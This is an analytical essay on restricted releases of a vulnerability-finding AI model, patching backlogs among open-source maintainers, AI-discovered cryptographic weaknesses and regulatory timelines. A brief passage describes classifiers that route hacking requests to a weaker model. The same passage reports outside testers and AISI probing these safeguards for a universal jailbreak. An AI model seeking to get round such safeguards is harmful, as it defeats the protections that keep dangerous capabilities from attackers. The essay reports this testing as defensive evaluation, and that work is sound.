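### Who got the model, and when

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else because the company did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous uses.

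The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had patched both flaws by the time of the announcement.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which about 200 organisations had at the time.

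A week later Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while only Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards against hacking. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. AISI, however, made progress towards one in a short test. As recently as 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release.

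The split lasted through the summer, apart from a suspension in June that the US government ordered, and access for defenders widened in steps. In August, Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions, which makes it much harder to misuse, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October, Anthropic merged its access programmes into three tiers, and hospitals, town utilities and individual researchers could apply for the lowest. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that this tier blocked 46 of 50 attempts in a test of multi-stage attacks, while the middle tier, for firms that test other people's defences with permission, blocked none.

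OpenAI runs a similar programme for its own models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies, which nobody elected, now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

### From finding a flaw to closing it

Finding a flaw is the first of five steps in fixing it. Somebody then has to reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. Next they report it to the maintainers, the people responsible for the program, who write and test a patch. Finally, everybody who runs the program has to install the patch. Releasing a patch can raise the risk for people who are slow to install it, since an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what the maintainers changed.

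People who find a software flaw customarily keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This gives maintainers a deadline and time to fix the flaw, and gives their users time to update.

Mythos Preview made the first step much faster. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

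Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws it rated serious and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75.

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of people, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. Anthropic said the number of patches was also low because the 90 days had barely begun and because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it.

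The first of those reasons should have mattered less by the autumn. The table gives the running totals for 2 November from Anthropic's dashboard on its open-source work (Anthropic, 2026), covering flaws of every severity.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
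| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or 12%, compared with 14% of the serious ones in May. Anthropic had made only about 2,500 of the reports by early September, so many were recent. But even if all 629 patches were for those earlier reports, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of them.

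Too few people were available to check and report flaws, and too few to fix them. Reviewers had checked a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of those they had confirmed. Maintainers could not keep up with the reports they received, which went to 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each. If one person fixed an average project's flaws one at a time, and each took the two weeks that a serious flaw takes, the last patch would be ready after 15 weeks, about two weeks past the 90-day deadline. A real project might be faster, since some of the two weeks is probably waiting time and many reports concern minor flaws, but a project with 40 reports and one volunteer would take far longer.

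Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. The new target is 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainers are making progress. There is a good argument for this, because a flaw that one model can find today another model may find next month, so secrecy protects users for less time than it used to. But the volunteer could still finish only about two serious patches in 30 days.

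AI can write many of the patches, and it already does for customers who own the code being scanned. Within three weeks of launching a scanning product for businesses, Anthropic counted more than 2,100 flaws that customers had patched with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers patched about 26 of Anthropic's findings a week in September and October. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw.

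### The dispute over 217 fixes

The harshest public assessment of Glasswing comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the same 37,966 findings with Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 7,349 of them and marked only 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic's total had grown by almost 12,000 findings, but the ledger had gained just 15 fixes. Garrity also searched the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and found 442 entries that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them.

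Patrick Cornelißen, who runs a German website on AI, replied two days later in *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026). He accepted the individual numbers but objected to how Garrity had read them. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patches because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, while the ledger had marked only 217 of those as fixed. More importantly, the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and patches it quietly, neither the ledger nor the dashboard records it.

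Cornelißen is right about the fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. The dashboard's count rose by 208 in the same two months that the ledger's rose by 15. The ledger seems to lag, perhaps because Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk. Even so, the models flagged about 57 new possible flaws for every patch in that period, so Garrity's main complaint still holds.

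The partners' own results are harder to judge. In a survey, some of them reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious. According to Todd, fewer than half of those surveyed said how many they had patched. There are some signs of faster repair, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with over five times the usual number of patches. But the most useful figure, the share of the serious flaws that partners have fixed, is not public, and outsiders can check only the part of the project that depends on volunteers.

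### What the reports cost the people who received them

Maintainers also dispute the quality of the findings. Anthropic reports a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the one-sixth of findings that outside firms reviewed. It also counts a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers see no need to fix it. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

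The first Mythos Preview scan of curl turned up little, but the project's maintainers later received a larger batch of reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had gone through 34 of them by November. Nineteen did not describe vulnerabilities, and six described minor ones. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of them from all sources.

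Maintainers responded differently to Cornelißen's own small project, which used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, checked each one and included reproducible evidence. They have fixed 80% of the flaws. That is 8 reports per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5. Cornelißen gives no dates or names, and the projects may have been easier, but the comparison suggests that the checking a maintainer must do can delay a fix as much as the number of reports does. Anthropic left more of that checking to maintainers when it began sending unreviewed findings in bulk to those who had asked for everything. In October it went further with a free scanning service whose users sort the findings themselves. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives its shortage of human reviewers as the background.

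The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects that much of the web depends on, paused all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October, following an earlier pause by curl. Ulises Gascón, who took part, reports in *Newsletter #017* (2026) that no emergency came during the break and that the foundation still published 34 flaws in September, a record. By late October it had published 146 in 2026, compared with three in all of 2025. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work, and Gascón thinks they need planned breaks to carry on. However, a break of nearly three weeks takes up about a sixth of a four-month buffer.

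Money for maintainers arrived early. By March 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, had funded $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with the reports, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Anthropic added $4 million in April. Its largest contribution, a $35 million fund announced in August, consists of credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use these to draft and test patches, but the credits don't pay volunteers for the time they spend reading them.

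### Twice as many flaws, and probably twice as many attacks on them

The rise in reported flaws went well beyond Glasswing. Gascón cites a count of 86,430 flaws added to the CVE list by 25 October, 123% more than by the same date in 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), and the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

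Because many more flaws were recorded in 2026, a steady share means that attackers exploited more of them. If they exploited 1.4% of the flaws in both years, they exploited about 540 of those recorded by late October 2025 and about 1,210 of those recorded by the same date in 2026. Some of the increase could come from security firms looking harder for attacks, and the count does not measure how much damage each attack did.

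AI-found flaws seem no more useful to attackers than others. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 of them, or 1.3%. At the usual rate, attackers would have used about six of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Only two such cases are known, which is slightly encouraging, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the programme worked, because maintainers usually learn of these flaws before anybody else and can patch them before the details are public. The count also excludes any flaws that criminals found with their own tools and have used without being noticed.

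In early September the ledger listed two findings as duplicates, meaning that somebody else had reported the same flaw. By November it listed more than 1,600. Garrity attributes this to findings waiting so long for review that other people report the flaws first. If so, people outside Anthropic are finding many of the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers. Some duplicates may also be flaws that Anthropic's models found twice.

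### Installing the patches, and the November outages

The last step falls to the organisations that use the software, and the evidence suggests they handle it poorly. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that across 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open had been open for more than 90 days. This exaggerates the typical delay, because flaws fixed within a week soon drop off the list while neglected ones stay for years. But attackers need only the neglected ones. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large companies closed or shelved findings they had not confirmed.

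Software makers have meanwhile released far more patches. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). A few days after that release, web developers had a week in which, Gascón writes, "everyone was patching everything at the same time". Gascón lists two critical flaws in the programming language PHP, one in Node.js, one in GitLab that dated back to 2014, and a company issuing website certificates whose secret keys anybody could work out.

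Installing patches without the usual tests can take a service down. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reports that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

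Only one of these outages has been officially linked to patching, and the others should not count as evidence that defenders are moving too fast. That one case still matters for how long patching takes, because an organisation that has seen an update take down an intelligence agency has a reason to test the next update for longer.

### Was the buffer long enough?

The first clear warning came in February 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had used Opus 4.6 to find over 500 flaws in open-source code that had gone undetected for decades. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of all such flaws it had fixed in 2025. Because Mozilla acted quickly, it had a working routine for handling AI reports before Mythos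 Preview arrived. Software defenders used most of their two-month warning, unlike schools, which had ignored 29 months of warning from GPT-3.

The table uses a buffer of 4 to 14 months, depending on whether developers of open-weight models reproduce the jump or stay on their old trend. For open-source maintainers, the work time is the eight months from early March to 2 November plus the time needed to clear the remaining reports at 26 patches a week. If every report needs a patch, 4,458 remain, which would take about 39 months. If only half need one, as curl's experience and the severity ratings suggest, the remaining work would take closer to 17 months.

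| Months | Start delay | Work time | Warning time | Buffer | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, for the flaws it fixed by May | up to 1 | up to 3 | 2 | 4–14 | 0 |
| Open-source maintainers, half the reports need a patch | 1 | 25 | 2 | 4–14 | 10–20 |
| Open-source maintainers, all the reports need a patch | 1 | 47 | 2 | 4–14 | 32–42 |

These figures leave out the thousands of possible flaws that nobody has reviewed, and the time users take to install patches. They also assume that maintainers will not get faster, which is probably too pessimistic, since the rate has already varied a lot. A project can also fix its worst flaws first, so the later months of an exposed period should be less dangerous than the early ones.

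Organisations with paid staff and control of their own code used the buffer well, as far as anyone can tell. Volunteers used it too, but it was much too short for them, and a somewhat longer one would not have changed that. One more month of restricted access would shorten the exposed period by one month. If half the reports need a patch, doubling the number of patches from November onwards would shorten it by more than eight months. Part of the buffer was wasted at Anthropic, where confirmed flaws waited to be reported. Hiring more reviewers in April would have reduced that delay, but it would also have sent more work to maintainers who were already asking for less.

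### If Anthropic had released the model to everybody in April

Without a buffer, Mozilla and other large software makers that acted quickly would have been exposed for up to two months instead of none. Most of the harm that the restriction prevented was probably in their products, because nearly everybody uses browsers and operating systems, and partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in the first month. The open-source scans also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built a working method for exploiting it to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. An attacker could have used that method to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The wolfSSL developers had patched the flaw by the time Anthropic described it in May.

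An April release would have changed less for the rest of the open-source world. Most of the flaws reported to maintainers were still unfixed in November, so attackers would have reached them some months earlier, but the maintainers' work would have taken just as long. More defenders would also have had the model, but they would mainly have found more flaws, which was already the fastest step, and maintainers would have received the surge of reports in spring.

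Two facts suggest that attacks would have risen without causing a general collapse. First, attackers already had useful AI. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that somebody had connected a language model to hacking tools and broken into 2,516 organisations in 106 countries through their FortiGate firewalls, with people only reviewing the results afterwards. Nobody outside Glasswing had Mythos Preview at the time, which suggests that many victims were vulnerable to much weaker systems. Second, the share of flaws that attackers exploited did not change after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April. However, GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, and attackers may need longer than seven months to learn to use such a model well.

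The average is also a poor guide to the worst case. A security executive told Todd that attackers choose flaws for their reach and value. One good exploit for a widely used program can do more damage than a thousand for obscure programs. A model that builds many more working exploits gives criminals more chances to attack such a flaw, and at the upper end of the buffer, they would have had those chances for 14 more months.

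How Anthropic released the model would also have mattered. If it had sold access through its own service, it could have watched for attacks, banned customers and added Fable 5's classifiers in June. If it had published the parameters, attackers would still have the unfiltered version today.

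## Replacing broken cryptography

A maintainer can usually repair a software flaw by changing some lines in one program. A weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, the mathematical procedure that programs follow to encrypt messages or sign documents, cannot be repaired this way, because even a program that follows the algorithm perfectly is weak. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to move to a different one, which can take decades.

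### How an algorithm weakens

Cryptographers rate an algorithm by the number of steps that the best known attack needs. P-256, a method based on the mathematics of elliptic curves that websites use widely, was meant to cost an attacker about 2^128 steps, so cryptographers say that it has 128 bits of security. Every discovery that halves the attacker's work removes one bit:

**time to break = 2^(bits of security) ÷ steps per second**

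An imaginary machine that makes a billion billion attempts a second would need about 11 trillion years to break an algorithm with 128 bits of security, 40,000 years at 100 bits and two weeks at 80 bits. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken once someone finds an attack that needs far less computation than the algorithm was designed to require. If an attack reduced P-256 to 100 bits, it would be broken in this sense, but nobody could yet use the attack to read a message. Because attacks improve and computers get cheaper, such a weakening is a warning that a practical attack may follow, often much later.

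### Twelve years of warning about SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Digital signature schemes usually sign only this fingerprint. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious one with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Finding a SHA-1 collision by brute force takes about 2^80 steps. In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer.

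A replacement, SHA-2, already existed. In 2006 NIST, the US standards agency, told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 after 2010, and later moved that date to 2013. But in early 2014 more than nine in ten website certificates, the signed files that prove a site's identity, still relied on SHA-1. A site that switched early risked losing visitors with old computers, and gained little while browsers still accepted SHA-1 certificates.

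Browser makers ended the use of SHA-1 certificates by setting a date. Microsoft announced in November 2013 that Windows would reject them from 2017, and Google followed in 2014 with warnings in Chrome that grew more severe. In October 2015 researchers estimated that producing a collision, two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, and certificate companies dropped a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year. Chrome stopped accepting them in January 2017. On 23 February, Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first collision, a pair of PDF files.

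| Months | Start delay | Work time | Warning time | Buffer | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites visited with Chrome | 105 | 38 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| US federal systems | 13 | 297 | 144 | 0 | 166 |

Chrome finished with a month to spare, after almost nine years in which hardly anything happened. Federal agencies started much earlier but will finish much later, because NIST has given them until the end of 2030 to remove SHA-1 from its last uses, most of which are less dangerous than signing certificates. The actual warning time may have been shorter, because an intelligence agency with enough computers could have secretly made a collision before 2017.

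Such delays can do harm, as they did with MD5, an older hash function. Wang and others published collisions for it in 2004. Eight years later, security researchers discovered Flame, spyware whose makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature.

### The move that was already under way

The largest replacement so far began in response to quantum computers rather than AI. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves, the methods behind most secure connections. NIST asked for replacements in December 2016 and published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. They are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which create digital signatures.

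Researchers spent much of that time attacking the candidates. According to Dustin Moody, who leads the work at NIST, every round of evaluation had eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*). In 2022, an attack broke SIKE, a late candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. An organisation that had rushed to adopt SIKE alone would have been worse off than one that had kept its existing encryption.

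Once the standards are set, the new methods still need software libraries, security certification, new chips and new certificates. Both ends of a connection need the new method before either can drop the old one. Some cards and sensors have no room for even the smallest ML-DSA signature, which is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment running for decades.

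Encryption has moved to post-quantum algorithms fastest because updates from a few browser makers and large hosting companies cover a great deal of traffic. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. The share of systems that have switched is probably much lower. Signatures are further behind, partly because they seemed less urgent, since a forger needs a working attack at the time of the forgery.

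Encrypted messages need protection earlier, since a spy can store them now and read them when an attack becomes available. By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb, an organisation is already late if the years its secrets must last, plus the years its migration will take, exceed the years until the attack. A ministry that must keep secrets for ten years and needs four years to migrate is late unless the attack is at least 14 years away.

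The official deadlines are looser than that. In June 2026 an executive order gave US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement, until 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for everything (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). NIST's final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), followed in October. It discourages the use of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, and NIST will forbid them after 2035 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030.

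### What happened in December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies disclosed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, said such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

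Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies involved. They announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both now plan to migrate their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner.

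The NSA's notice had called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", which sounds much worse than the joint assessment. Both can be right if the attack is still impractical, because an attack that becomes usable in ten years matters to a network whose secrets must last for decades but not to somebody checking a bank balance. Whitehouse took a similar view. He said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner, and that it was new and valid but criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its 2030 deadline and told organisations to stop treating it as optional.

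NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up, and plans to bring forward its dates for retiring the old methods. Google set the shortest deadline. Johnson reports that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an issuer's P-256 key. Website owners therefore have a little over three months, whereas more than two years passed between Google's first SHA-1 plan and the final cut-off.

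Bitcoin owners authorize payments with signatures based on a different elliptic curve from P-256. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low on 3 December, according to Constantin's *Prince* (2026). That day four wallets untouched since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, safer address formats, according to a CoinDesk passage quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). After the companies' announcement the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then lost the gain, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Traders knew no more than anybody else, so the price is weak evidence of the size of the risk. But Bitcoin has an unusually long work time, because no company can update it for everyone, and once the network has agreed on new signatures, each owner still has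 to move their own coins.

### Guessing which algorithm is weak

Within hours, outsiders began to work out what the companies had found. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) compared the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for with those it still tolerated, and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that ordinary computers could exploit this. Hurst was less sure what the list implied, because the NSA's earlier rules had already required larger curves and larger RSA keys. The security expert Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense of the word. Google's choice of P-256 a day later fits this, though Google gave no reason.

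None of this is confirmation, but it shows why warning people about a secret is difficult. Attackers can use instructions that are useful to defenders to work out where to search, while vague instructions help defenders less. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected, which covers nearly every system that has not migrated.

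In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears that this will lead to a rushed upgrade, without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer problem, and that important services will go down during it. One precaution is a hybrid connection, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Google recommends it for key agreement.

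### Publishing and withholding

Anthropic had published its earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Mythos Preview had helped find on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. None of these attacks threatened a system in use. Anyone could study the methods, and NIST could assess the November result and stand by its standards within days.

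That kind of checking matters because a claimed attack may be wrong. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can test a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, by running the code, but that checking a small theoretical speed-up, like the one on AES, often takes human experts. In December the public had to rely on two companies and two governments. Green had argued in July that the middle of a migration was the ideal time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography in public, because people could still change their choice of replacement (quoted in Willison, 2026).

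The argument for secrecy is much stronger for algorithms already in use. People usually wait 90 days before publishing a software flaw, which would be far too short for a government that needs until 2030. The SHA-1 case also suggests that publication alone doesn't make people hurry, since most website owners did nothing for almost nine years after the 2005 paper. The December warning had hardly any technical content, yet it led to a new browser deadline and two accelerated migrations in under a week. The response was faster partly because the standards and much of the software were ready this time. The threat of quantum computers had given defenders a decade's head start against an attack that came from another source. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, the nearly eight years of work on standards would have been added to the time needed to migrate.

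### How long the secret has to last

The table uses the work remaining on 5 December 2026 and assumes that people meet each official deadline by the end of its year. The two buffers are invented, because nobody outside the companies and governments knows how hard the discoveries are to repeat or how close they are to a practical attack.

| System | Months of work left | Exposed if a practical attack spreads after 12 months | Exposed if it spreads after 36 months |
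|---|---|---|---|
| Website issuers' P-256 keys in Chrome | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | up to 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Most important US federal systems, key agreement | 49 | 37 | 13 |
| Most important US federal systems, signatures | 61 | 49 | 25 |
| All other US federal systems | 109 | 97 | 73 |

Withholding a result lengthens the buffer only until somebody else finds it, steals it or develops a better one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three rival groups are looking for it and each has a 20% chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that all three fail for a year is 0.8^3, or 51%. The chance that they all fail for four years, roughly until the 2030 deadlines, is 0.8^12, or 7%. This calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that their yearly chance stays at 20%, although better models would raise it.

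Some discoveries in cryptography have stayed secret much longer than others. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and three academics reinvented it in 1977. IBM's researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, by 1974 but kept it quiet at the NSA's request. The academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses found in 2026, in which case the rushed migration could have been avoided, but there is no public evidence either way.

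The two companies' discoveries are a bad sign for keeping such weaknesses secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether they found the same weakness, but even if they found different ones, more than one team can now find them. But the two companies have more similar models and researchers than most rivals do, so two discoveries in a few months don't imply that a weaker laboratory would succeed as quickly. In their announcement, they acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

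A company could also choose not to look for weaknesses in cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) recounts a 30 November report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, for fear of a result that could "melt the internet". In their joint announcement, the companies defended testing, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Stopping makes sense if the main danger is a leak from the company, but much less sense if others are close to finding the same weaknesses.

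The method would also stop being secret if a public model could find the weakness, because any customer could ask the model for it. So both companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards would have to hold for at least four years to protect federal systems that follow the current timetable, and they would not apply to an open-weight model with the same ability.

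## How lawmakers responded to ChatGPT and its successors

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few governments had a body for chatbots comparable to NIST, which could set a date for retiring RSA because federal agencies already had to follow its standards. Over the next four years, officials tried an emergency privacy order, administrative rules, executive orders, statutes and a voluntary accord. The quickest came four months after the release, and the slowest will not fully apply until 2028.

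### Two theories about law and shocks

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert edited a book on it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). The gap arises because statutes describe a technology as it was when they were drafted, and legislatures, agencies and courts take years to revise them. On this view, lawmaking is slow and alarm does little to speed it up, so a sudden release leaves the law further behind.

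Political scientists who study disasters have reason to expect a better response. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that are usually separate: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists have been working on, and the political mood. A crisis or an election can briefly bring them together, opening what Kingdon called a policy window. Someone with a finished proposal can then attach it to the problem everyone is worried about. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines the shocks that open these windows, known as focusing events. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the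 spill.

If focusing events work this way, a startling release shortens the start delay, but it shortens the work time only if somebody has already drafted the law. Both theories can be true of the same release, since a shock may speed up a law that still arrives too late. Neither implies that the law will be good. Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), treats it as a separate question whether the people who changed a policy after a catastrophe learned anything from it.

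### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses and required risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. Most other uses carried almost no duties. A general chatbot fitted badly into this scheme because the same model can both write poems and rank job applicants. GPT-3 had been available to developers for ten months when the Commission made its proposal, so it had a warning, but it proposed nothing specific to such models.

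EU governments noticed the gap before the public did. France, which was chairing their negotiations, proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022. Six days after ChatGPT's release, the governments agreed on a joint position that included a version of these duties but left most of the detail for later. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal stream already contained the French proposal when ChatGPT was released.

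ChatGPT made the regulation of large AI models urgent and much more contested. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties for their developers. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. Under the EU's final AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations.

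The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Developers of models already on the market by then got two more years to comply.

The 10^25 threshold is a small example of the pacing problem. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, it would increase about tenfold in the 20 months between the political agreement and the first duties. A model that only just reached the threshold would have been one of the largest in the world at the start of that period and about a tenth the size of the largest by the end. The drafters expected this and let the Commission change the threshold without a new law.

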